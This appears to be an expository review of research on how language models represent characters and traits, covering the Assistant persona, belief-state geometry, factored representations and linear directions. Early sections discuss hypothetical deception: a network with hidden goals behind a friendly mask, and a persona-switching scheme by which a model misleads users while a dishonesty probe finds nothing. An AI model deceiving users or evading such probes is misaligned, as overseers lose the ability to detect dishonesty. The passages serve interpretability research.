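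A factual error does not by itself count against the persona account. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues point out that the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. Neither explanation implies that the author has stopped writing a character. The line would count against the persona account if it served some other purpose, such as hiding a coded message in the digits. Marks and colleagues attribute most of chatbots' strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the network's own limits. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because when a critic finds behaviour that fits no character, a defender can always reply that the network simulated a character badly.

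Sometimes a chat model isn't playing the Assistant at all. When a user's whole message was a template placeholder, the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python. It had apparently continued the conversation as if it were part of a program.

### Whether the Assistant is in charge

Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant's character explains everything a chatbot does. They frame this as a question about agency, which they define roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about what actions will lead to, and acting to get the preferred result.

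The "masked shoggoth" view is at one extreme. It is named after a popular image of a tentacled alien holding up a friendly mask, in which the alien is the network and the mask is the Assistant. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor who makes Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay, though the network, unlike the actor, isn't human. If this view is right, someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still be unpleasantly surprised by the network's behavior.

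At the other extreme, the network is like a simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Post-training may change the Assistant's traits or add something like a filter on the output, but all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters, not the engine.

Marks and colleagues offer evidence against the strongest form of each. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a chat. The model treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. If the network had a coherent agenda of its own, we might expect to see signs of it here, but the researchers typically see none.

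In the other experiment, the user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The researchers stopped the text during the user's turn, just before the result, and let the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty versions of the test, the chat model favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the base model typically gave each about an even chance. Coins don't favour the Assistant, so a pure predictor would not be expected to either. But the result fits several explanations. The network may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may simply affect the network's predictions for every speaker.

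Between the extremes, post-training might build a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. One of their examples shows how this could defeat attempts to detect lying by reading a variable for dishonesty. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character is lying and a probe for dishonest characters might detect nothing, even though the system as a whole misleads its users.

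The trouble could also come from the plot, because a network that predicts stories may predict one in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant at the start of that story does not plan to become corrupt, just as Tom may not know that Ruth means to have him arrested in chapter nine. The relevant variable, if there is one, describes the implied author or the kind of story, and measuring the Assistant's honesty would miss it.

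There are reasons to expect a language model's agency to come mostly from the characters it simulates. Once a network can simulate agents with all sorts of goals, adapting one of them is an easy way to satisfy post-training, and Marks and colleagues think training tends to reuse existing mechanisms, as evolution reused the bones of the forelimb for wings and flippers. But networks that learned Go from scratch became goal-directed without human characters to draw on, so characters aren't the only possible source of agency. Marks and colleagues say their observations give little evidence either way overall, and they are unsure which view is right.

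### What counts as the individual

Even if the Assistant is in charge, it isn't obvious how many Assistants there are. Someone with two chat windows open might be talking to one individual or two. Beckmann and Butlin address this question, assuming that language models have states enough like beliefs and intentions to make it worth asking.

The network as a whole is a poor candidate, because it may play an honest neighbour in one conversation and Tom in the next. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process a single conversation on several machines and many conversations on each machine. That leaves what they call the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. They defend this choice by noting that a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and draws on them later. When Claude wrote a line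 of verse ending in "rabbit", for example, a feature for that word was active before the line began and influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. This process resembles forming an intention and carrying it out, and the transcript doesn't record it.

A long conversation can turn the Assistant into a persona that Beckmann and Butlin call Aura, who claims to be conscious and has different wishes. On what they call the instance-persona view, one mind has then replaced another. An opponent can cite Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. People usually regard him as the same man afterwards. Aura's case is similar because Aura keeps access to everything the network stored while it was playing the Assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin count this as a real weakness of the view.

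They also looked at how Aura persists from one reply to the next. They edited the activations stored for the model's own earlier replies, moving them towards the Assistant, without changing the words of the conversation. The unedited model, asked ten times who it was, called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. The model therefore carries some of the character forward in its stored activations, rather than working it out again from the transcript alone.

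Beckmann and Butlin's boldest proposal is the model-persona view, which holds that the same mind returns whenever a conversation brings a given network back to the same character. On this view, a user who loses his account and later gets the same network to play Aura again has found the same individual, even though she remembers nothing of him. Two copies of Aura in separate conversations might also believe contradictory things at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin don't think either problem refutes the view, but it requires characters to occupy distinct regions of activation space without blending into one another, and they have only partial evidence for that. They conclude that the virtual instance view and both persona views remain possible.

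### Whether "simulation" explains anything

Critics of *Simulators* object that its vocabulary can give a false sense of understanding. Saying that a model wrote a lie because it was simulating a liar tells us very little about what happened inside the network. The idea is also sometimes wrong as an account of the mechanism. For example, a web page might print a large number followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the page began with the primes and multiplied them. A network can't predict the primes by imitating that person, because it has to work them out from the product, which is much harder.

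Defenders reply that the critics have misread the claim. In their view, the simulation is the growing text, and the network supplies the rule that takes it from one step to the next, so the claim doesn't require a miniature Tom inside the network. This reading still gives a useful rule of thumb for predicting a base model's output, which is to work out what sort of person or process probably produced the text so far and then ask what it would write next. Shanahan and colleagues said from the start that they took no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters.

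The reply works, but it means that calling the network a "simulator" implies nothing about its internal variables, so the term can't be evidence that the network has a variable for Tom's honesty. The persona selection model, by contrast, includes the claim that the network maintains a model of the Assistant's traits and reuses what it learned from other characters. Researchers can test this claim by examining the network's internal representations.

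### Why simulation doesn't imply compactness

A network can explicitly represent every character without using a few shared variables. It could store ten thousand characters separately, each with complete instructions for how that character talks and behaves, so that a pirate's honesty is stored separately from a librarian's. Another network could have a short list of adjustable traits and produce each character by setting them. With enough storage, the two networks could assign the same probability to every token of every text. Their losses would then be equal, and both would be simulators in janus's sense.

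The persona selection model is also compatible with either design. Post-training could select the Assistant from a catalogue and edit its entry, or it could adjust the shared traits. In the catalogue, changing the activations to make the pirate more honest would leave the librarian unchanged, but with a shared variable the same change should make either of them more honest.

Real networks have limited capacity, and they can represent more if characters share circuitry. For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize that characters use largely the same circuitry, with a few directions adjusting how it operates. But limited capacity doesn't determine what the characters share. For example, a pirate and a naval officer could draw on the same vocabulary and knowledge of ships while the network stored each one's honesty separately.

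## Deciding whether a few shared variables are enough

A network can save space on characters in two ways. The first, called factoring, is to store each trait separately instead of storing every combination of traits. A pirate and a naval officer are then two lists of settings, with one entry per trait. The second is to use one number for several traits that tend to occur together in people. Factoring keeps the number of dimensions from growing as fast as the number of trait combinations, but it still needs an entry for every trait, so only correlation between traits can make the list shorter.

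### What a good predictor has to remember

The number of dimensions depends on what the network has to store. This is the predictive vector, the summary of past text required for the best possible prediction. If two texts have the same predictive vector, any given continuation has the same probability after both, no matter how much their wording differs.

Deciding whether a few shared variables are enough takes more than next-token probabilities. Suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and an observer starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. If she reads "01", she knows the random digit comes next. If she reads "10", she knows it doesn't, but she can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. In both cases she gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but she gives the digit after that a 100% chance of being 0 in the first case and a 25% chance in the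 second.

Her predictive vector lists the probabilities of the three points in the cycle. It is (0, 0, 1) after "01" and (½, ½, 0) after "10". The machine is an example of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The observer updates this vector, her belief state, with each token:

new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting token x while moving from the first to the second. Multiplying ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by the column of ones, **1**, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. The update is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that can change as the text goes on.

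In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next token stores this vector. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For this process, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Using linear regression, the researchers found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream on which the activations formed the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, which shows that the regression alone doesn't produce the fractal.

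A second process printed two random bits and then a third that depended on both. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit, but the network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). This matters for honesty, which may make no difference to the next word for pages and then determine what Tom says to Mrs Kaur. However, the full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers, and not in the last layer alone, so a researcher who examines a single layer might miss such a variable.

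### Storing traits separately

Suppose a model tracks whether a writer is honest and whether she is Scottish. The model's probabilities for the four combinations add up to one, so it takes three numbers to specify them all. If the two traits are independent given the text so far, two numbers are enough. For example, if she is 70% likely to be honest and 20% likely to be Scottish, the probability that she is both is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the other three probabilities can be calculated in the same way.

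Suppose she now writes "wee", a word that Scottish writers use four times as often as others, whether or not they are honest. The probability that she is Scottish rises to 50%, and the probability that she is honest stays at 70%. The two traits are still independent, so the model can update the probability of each without using the other. Traits are conditionally independent given the text if they stay independent whatever words the text contains.

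Keeping a separate record for each trait saves far more dimensions when there are more traits. A belief about a trait with three levels, such as honest, evasive and dishonest, takes two numbers, because the three probabilities sum to one. Ten such traits have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so a joint record of every combination takes 59,048 dimensions, while ten separate records take 20 in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, proved that keeping a separate record for each trait loses no information when the traits are conditionally independent and the beliefs about them start out independent. They also proved that a linear map converts the joint record into the separate ones, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others. This shows that such a representation is possible, and they then tested whether networks learn it.

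The training data came from five hidden processes, each of which emitted one symbol at every step. Three processes used an alphabet of three symbols and two used an alphabet of four. The researchers replaced each combination of five symbols with an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. The transformer saw only these numbers, with no indication that each one stood for five symbols or that there were five processes. Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint record of all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored record, which tracks each process separately, varies in 5 × 2 = 10.

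In the first experiment the processes were independent. The researchers counted how many principal components it took to cover 95% of the variance in the activations. The joint record would need 135 components and the factored one 10. The untrained network needed about 100, and the number fell to 11 during training. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint record, also learned the factored one. The researchers then varied one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, to find the directions in which it moved the activations. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, and all five together took 12, so their subspaces hardly overlapped.

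The second experiment linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behavior depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. The network again used about 10 dimensions. Traits can therefore affect one another and still be factored. For instance, if Tom's lies make him nervous, a model can still represent his honesty and nervousness separately, provided it can infer from the text which words reveal which trait.

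In the third experiment this condition failed. The researchers replaced tokens with random ones, with a probability that ranged from 0.1% to 50% across runs. The network can't distinguish the random tokens from the others, and each random token gives it wrong evidence about all five processes at once. Its estimates of the processes should therefore become correlated, so that keeping a separate record of each loses information. At every noise level, the network's representation still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and added more only later. With up to 5% noise, it barely departed from the factored form. From 10% upwards, it used more and more dimensions but still ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

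Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, because the networks factored early in training even when this made their predictions worse. A more ordinary explanation is that learning each process separately reduces loss a lot, learning the correlations between them reduces it only a little more, and training tends to pick up large gains first. Both explanations predict that networks find separate variables early, but only a built-in bias would persist through very long training.

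Recurrent networks also factored, though less sharply. A small one needed 10 components and one twice as wide needed 16.

None of these results implies that a language model has few variables for character. The network used about ten dimensions because the researchers chose to generate its data from five processes. If the data had five thousand independent traits, the same theory would predict thousands of dimensions. The theory is also consistent with a network that has one variable for honesty about money and another for honesty at work.

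### One falsehood with two explanations

The experiments with independent processes made factoring easier because each token corresponded to exactly one set of five symbols, so the network could always work out what each process had done. Words rarely identify their causes this clearly. If a seller writes that a car has done 40,000 miles and the service record shows 90,000, she may be lying or she may not have checked.

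Suppose half of all sellers are honest and half are knowledgeable about cars, independently. An honest and knowledgeable seller makes a false statement 10% of the time. Everyone else does so 50% of the time, because a seller who doesn't know the facts gets half of them wrong whatever her intentions. One false statement changes the probabilities as follows:

| Seller | Probability before | Chance of a false statement | Probability after |
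|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, knowledgeable | 4/16 | 10% | 1/16 |
| Honest, ignorant | 4/16 | 50% | 5/16 |
| Dishonest, knowledgeable | 4/16 | 50% | 5/16 |
| Dishonest, ignorant | 4/16 | 50% | 5/16 |

The probabilities that she is honest and that she is knowledgeable have each fallen from 1/2 to 3/8. Suppose we read in the next sentence that she has been a mechanic for thirty years. Ignorance can no longer explain what she said, so the probability that she is honest should fall to 1/6. If we read instead that she has never looked under a bonnet, it should return to 1/2. A model that keeps only the two separate probabilities would leave the probability that she is honest at 3/8 in both cases.

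Honesty and competence are therefore not conditionally independent given the words, even if they are unrelated in the population. Malice is not conditionally independent of either one. For example, bad advice about a medicine can come from a writer who wants to do harm, one who will say anything to sound clever, or one who has confused two drugs. Evidence against any of these explanations makes the others more likely.

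After learning that the seller is a mechanic, the ideal observer gives her next statement a 43% chance of being false, while the model with separate numbers gives it 35%. Ignoring the dependence between beliefs therefore increases the model's prediction loss on that statement by an average of 0.02 bits. In the earlier population of honest and careless writers, knowing the writer's type reduced the loss by 0.21 bits per statement. Shai and colleagues measure dependence between beliefs by their total correlation, which is the relative entropy between the joint record and the one rebuilt from the separate records. (Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits needed when using the second set of probabilities if the first is right.) In this example, the total correlation is 0.09 bits after the false statement. Discarding the dependence at that point can increase the total loss over the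 remaining text by at most 0.09 bits on average.

The extra prediction error is small enough that a network might never learn to remove it, but a network that did wouldn't need 59,048 dimensions. It could represent honesty, malice and competence jointly, which at three levels each takes 3³ − 1 = 26 dimensions, and store the other seven traits separately in 14, for a total of 40. So a representation can be compact even when the traits aren't conditionally independent, as long as the dependencies involve only a few traits at a time. If every trait depended on every other, in the way that a random token affects all five processes at once, the reduction in dimensions could disappear.

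A more serious problem is that researchers may misread what a variable means. If a model can seldom tell liars from ignorant people, it might predict text nearly as well with one variable for reliability as with separate variables for honesty and knowledge. The reliability variable would fall whenever the writer said something false. A researcher who compared honest texts with dishonest ones would find this variable and might call it honesty. But raising it would make the model more accurate as well as more honest, and a well-informed liar would be hard to place on it because such a person is knowledgeable but dishonest.

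A linear probe can't distinguish these possibilities. The probability of honesty is the sum of the joint probabilities of all the honest types, and a sum is a linear function, so a probe can read honesty from a joint record as easily as from a separate one. Mentioning the mechanic's thirty years of experience would be a better test. If the network had fully separate variables, this evidence of her expertise wouldn't change the reading for honesty. The reading would drop with a joint record and probably rise with a single variable for reliability.

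### From printed symbols to prose

All of this theory concerns processes that someone has specified completely, which nobody can do for English. Two experiments from 2026 narrow the gap between those processes and English.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six ordinary language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, long strings of the letters F, Q and V. The strings came from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. After the language models had read thousands of letters, linear probes could recover belief states from their activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in a model's activations with an unrelated one, the model's predictions became much worse. This is good evidence that belief states also occur outside tiny networks trained on a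 single process. But the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions stopped improving, and the predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only as good as those of an observer who remembers the last three to five letters. Its activations usually held enough information for better predictions, so a language model may track a hidden variable more accurately than its output suggests.

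The other experiment used prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden mechanism steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The mechanism treated the eight as if they were arranged in a ring, staying on one for about 20 tokens and then moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on these documents alone.

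The new network tracked the hidden variable imperfectly. A probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance and 76% for an ideal observer that knew the steering mechanism and the steered model's exact probabilities. The probe's R² against the ideal observer's beliefs was 0.49. Most of this fit came from recognising the eight styles of text, since a network trained on documents in which the direction jumped at random, with no ring, still reached 0.41 on the same test.

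The ring was harder to find. Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first switch, so that traces of a neighbouring state couldn't produce a ring by themselves. The average activations for the eight states formed no ring along their two leading principal components, but a search for the best-fitting circle found one that accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea suggests that the ring wasn't dominant because the variable was of little use to the network, supplying only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token.

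If a statement is 15 tokens long, even that is five to ten times as much as honesty supplied in the earlier population. But honesty lasts for a whole document, or a whole career, instead of 20 tokens. Still, we should expect a variable like honesty to account for little of the variance in a network's activations, so counting dimensions by variance could miss it. The factoring experiments have the same problem, because covering 95% of the variance leaves out 5%, which could include weak records of how traits go together.

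Looking for the right shape is no more reliable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a search for such shapes in large pretrained models, warns that a group of features can form a triangle because each one covers a different range of contexts, even if the network doesn't represent a mixture of beliefs.

### Traits that go together in people

Suppose researchers score many people on ten traits, each with the same spread, and every pair of traits has the same correlation r. The first principal component then covers (1 + 9r)/10 of the variance. If the traits are uncorrelated, that is 10%, and no axis covers more than any other. At r = 0.5 it is 55%, and at r = 0.9 it is 91%, so a single number would describe people nearly as well as all ten scores.

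Correlations between traits help prediction most when the text has revealed one trait and the next words depend on another. If a character has cheated at cards and the scene moves to his tax return, a model can rely on how card cheats usually behave if the text hasn't yet shown him filling in a form. Once the text has shown him filling in several, his record on tax is a better guide. Shai and colleagues note a similar mathematical result, that when words bear on each trait separately, beliefs that start out correlated tend to become independent as evidence accumulates.

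In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used this kind of correlation to explain why models seemed to have some internal notion of truth, although nobody had labelled their training text as true or false. They proposed that reliable sources resemble one another, for example in formality and in agreeing on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent the whole cluster.

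Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model began to produce it, with a weighted F1 score (which allows for unequal classes) of about 65%. They then fine-tuned the model on true answers to some of the questions. Its share of truthful answers to the other questions rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge, although the facts were unrelated. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. The effect was much weaker on a second set of misconceptions, where training on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the answer to many of the original questions is simply "no", so some of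 the gain may come from learning to contradict the questioner.

Their synthetic experiment is more informative because it changed the training data. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. They trained small transformers on equations that each began with the name of the agent that supposedly wrote it. In one version, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false one. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different selection of operators, so no agent was generally truthful.

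The researchers then asked about agents whom the model had never seen use a particular operator. How well a shared variable for truthfulness worked depended on the correlation in the data. Where the cluster existed, the model gave true answers for an agent who had been truthful about the other three operators, and false answers for one who had been untruthful about them. Where it didn't exist, the model answered incorrectly for the truthful agent, because the most similar agent in its training data happened to be untruthful about that operator.

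In the version with the cluster, probes could recover both answers from the model's activations just before it gave one. For the truthful agent, for instance, a probe recovered the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 24% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and used the agent's type to choose between them. In this way, one variable could control many behaviours without storing any of them.

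Joshi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that sentences in real text don't start with their author's name. Another limitation, which matters for character, is that they define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts accept. A sincere believer in a quack remedy therefore counts as untruthful, while a con man who quotes the right figures counts as truthful. The variable they found is closer to reliability than to honesty.

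When people rate themselves and others on long lists of adjectives, the ratings are correlated and tend to reduce to five dimensions, which psychologists call the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure in a language model's probabilities. They showed the model 208 personal stories, asked it for one adjective to describe each story's author, and recorded the probability it gave to each of 100 adjectives. Five components explained 74.3% of the variance, and each corresponded to one of the Big Five.

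This result shows that a model can recover personality from a story that doesn't name it, but not how many dimensions would be needed to describe real people. GPT-4 wrote the stories after being told to play characters with each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low on the Big Five, so the instructions made the characters differ along five independent dimensions. The adjectives also came from a standard list designed to mark the same five traits. Even so, the match was imperfect, since the adjective with the largest weight on the component for extraversion was "careless", which belongs to conscientiousness.

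*Personality Latents*, which fitted a 128-dimensional vector to each person from their own posts, comes much closer to a test on real people. For people not seen in training, linear probes recovered all four Myers-Briggs axes, with scores between 0.644 and 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the three leading components accounted for only 22.6% of the variance between people, and the study reports that none of the top ten correlated significantly with any of the axes.

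That second finding is weaker than it sounds. The strongest correlation was 0.393, between the second component and the axis from thinking to feeling. Among 120 people, the number with Myers-Briggs labels in the study's other tests, a correlation that large would normally be significant even after a correction for 40 comparisons. The directions for the four axes were also nearly at right angles, but this is little evidence of factoring, because their average absolute cosine of 0.105 is close to the average of about 0.07 for random directions in 128 dimensions. The leading components may have a low share because a vector that helps a model predict someone's posts has to cover their hobbies, slang and punctuation as well as their personality.

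The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Suh and colleagues measured how a model uses the vocabulary people have developed for describing one another. So did Geng and colleagues, whose trait directions varied mostly along two axes. That vocabulary may well be compact even if people's writing is not. *Personality Latents* measured differences in the writing itself and found that no small set of axes dominated.

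Neither study measured honesty or malice. The Myers-Briggs axes don't cover either, and the 100 adjectives include "selfish" and "unkind" but not "honest", "deceitful" or "malicious". So neither study shows how closely honesty about money correlates with honesty at work or in marriage, and the case for a single shared variable depends on that correlation.

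## Deriving why a trait becomes a direction

Even if a single number could predict how honest a person is about everything, a network wouldn't have to store that number along one straight line. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks do store each such quantity along one straight line.

### Reading, writing and word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that researchers had used "linear" for several different claims. One is that a linear probe can read a concept from the activations. Another is that adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. The oldest is that the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and to the step between any other pair of words that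 differ only in gender.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out one of the stronger versions of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the whole activation vector is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that people disagree about how many features the hypothesis covers. Known counterexamples have already refuted the claim that it covers all features, while the claim that it covers only some can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features covered. They propose stating the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data, and specifying whether the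 feature is merely present or also affects the output. The explanation of chatbots' characters needs the claim to hold for traits such as honesty and malice, but not for features such as the days of the week.

### The argument from the softmax

By the last layer, a model has turned the text so far into one vector, the context vector λ. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y). The model takes the dot product of the two (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results), which gives each token a score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

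P(y | text) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / sum over all tokens y′ of exp(λ · γ(y′))

If we divide the probability of token a by the probability of token b, the denominators cancel. Taking the natural logarithm gives

ln [ P(a | text) / P(b | text) ] = λ · (γ(a) − γ(b))

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. It depends linearly on the context vector, however complicated the rest of the network is.

Consider two unfinished sentences, "The man who wrote this recipe is a" and "The man who parked here is a". A friendly writer continues the first with "fool" rather than "friend" at odds of 1 to 40, and the second at odds of 1 to 4. Suppose both odds are eight times higher for a hostile writer, which adds ln 8, or 2.08, to the log-odds in each case, while the odds of "chef" versus "driver" are the same for both writers.

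To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two entries. Let "fool" minus "friend" be (1, 1), and "chef" minus "driver" be (1, 0). The context vectors then have to be as follows:

| Sentence | Writer | Context vector | Fool : friend | Chef : driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Friendly | (3, −6.69) | 1 : 40 | 20 : 1 |
| Recipe | Hostile | (3, −4.61) | 1 : 5 | 20 : 1 |
| Parking | Friendly | (−3, 1.61) | 1 : 4 | 1 : 20 |
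| Parking | Hostile | (−3, 3.69) | 2 : 1 | 1 : 20 |

The context vectors for the two sentences are far apart, but hostility adds (0, 2.08) to both. This is the only vector that adds 2.08 to the sum of the two entries and nothing to the first entry. If the vectors had a third entry that was zero in every output vector, hostility could change that entry differently for recipes and parking without affecting any prediction. So the change in the context vector is the same everywhere, except in any part that doesn't affect the predictions. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens and context vectors have only thousands of entries, so there is usually no such part.

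The direction for reading a trait can differ from the direction for writing it. In the example, (1, 1) reads the odds of "fool" against "friend". Adding (1.04, 1.04) would also raise those log-odds by 2.08, but it would multiply the odds of "chef" by 2.8, making the hostile note about parking more likely to turn to cooking. Park and colleagues proved that, in general, the vector that changes a concept has a positive dot product with the vector that reads that concept, and a dot product of zero with the vectors that read concepts that can vary independently of it.

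They also showed that training doesn't determine the angles between directions. If we double the first entry of every context vector and halve the first entry of every output vector, every probability stays the same, but angles and lengths change. So whether honesty and malice lie at right angles, and how much variance the leading axis covers, depend partly on a choice of units that doesn't affect the predictions. Park and colleagues chose the units so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the evidence for this geometry, arguing that the right angles also appear where the theory gives no reason for them. Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

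### How constant the shift must be

The factor of eight can vary between contexts, as long as hostility's effects on different words stay in the same proportion. If every one of its shifts is half as large in letters to a bank, the change in the context vector is half as long but points in the same direction.

The change has thousands of entries, so it takes thousands of word pairs to determine it completely. Hostile football fans and hostile academics may both use "fool" but otherwise have little in common, since the fans swear and the academics write "surprisingly, the authors fail to cite". If 500 word pairs respond to hostility in the same way in both settings, the two changes agree only in the part of the space that those 500 differences span. A persona vector averaged over many settings would contain this shared part, plus an average of everything else.

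Park and colleagues looked for shared directions in the output vectors of LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, using word pairs for 27 concepts such as plurals, gender, capital cities and translation. For each concept, they checked whether the difference between the words of one pair pointed the same way as the average difference over the other pairs. The match was much closer than for random word pairs in every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. They also derived a vector for changing each concept. With the prompt "Long live the", adding more and more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. None of the 27 concepts is a character trait, and it would be hard to find word pairs that differ only in malice.

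### From words to latent concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) develops this kind of reasoning into a theory of where linear representations come from. In the paper's model, text comes from a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of them and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the person is royal but not whether they are a man or a woman. The next token, "king" or "queen", then reveals the value of every concept.

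Suppose a trained model gives the same log-odds of male to female in every context that leaves gender open. Then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so the two differences are equal except for any component orthogonal to all of those vectors. This is the hostility argument with the roles of contexts and words exchanged.

The condition on the log-odds holds if the concepts are independent of one another. If a concept depends directly on n others, Jiang and colleagues proved only that the differences fit into at most 2ⁿ dimensions, and they cite truthfulness as a case where other researchers had found several dimensions. If honesty were directly linked to three other traits, for example, the limit would be eight. This complicates the larger explanation. One variable can replace several because traits are correlated in people,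 but those correlations also remove the guarantee that the variable is a single direction.

In simulations, however, the guarantee wasn't necessary. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies. The average cosine between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. The researchers attribute this to the way networks learn.

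### What gradient descent adds

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Many settings of the weights may give the same loss, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias.

Suppose the text has already said that the ruler is a woman. The probability of "king" should then be zero, but a softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps making the vectors longer, and their starting positions matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the context vectors stay fixed, the word differences for a concept all turn towards the same direction, the one that separates the concept's two values by the widest margin. If the context vectors are trained too, and start with equal lengths and at right angles to the word differences and to one another,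 the change between contexts also turns towards that direction, so the reading and writing directions coincide.

The proof covers only one concept, two contexts and a simplified loss. To test the idea on a real model, Jiang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the same passages in two languages and averaged the difference between the context vectors. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with the matching word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. They suggest this may be partly because abstract concepts need more than one dimension.

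Two more detailed analyses make this mechanism look less relevant to character. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, treated the whole vocabulary at once, again with fixed context vectors. Among tokens that sometimes follow a context, the log-odds settle at the values observed in the data. The part of the solution that keeps growing only separates tokens that follow the context from tokens that never do. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, also trained the context vectors. They found that the growing part comes to dominate and depends on which tokens can follow a context, but not on how often they do.

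Hostile and friendly writers can both write "fool" and "friend", but they differ in how often, so the growing part would be the same for both. Implicit bias might give a direction to "never swears", but it offers little reason to expect one for ordinary hostility. The analysis also assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as its vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss can hardly fall further. Zhao and colleagues' first test used a transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and vectors of 128 entries, but real models are far from these conditions. The explanation for character traits therefore depends mostly on the log-odds.

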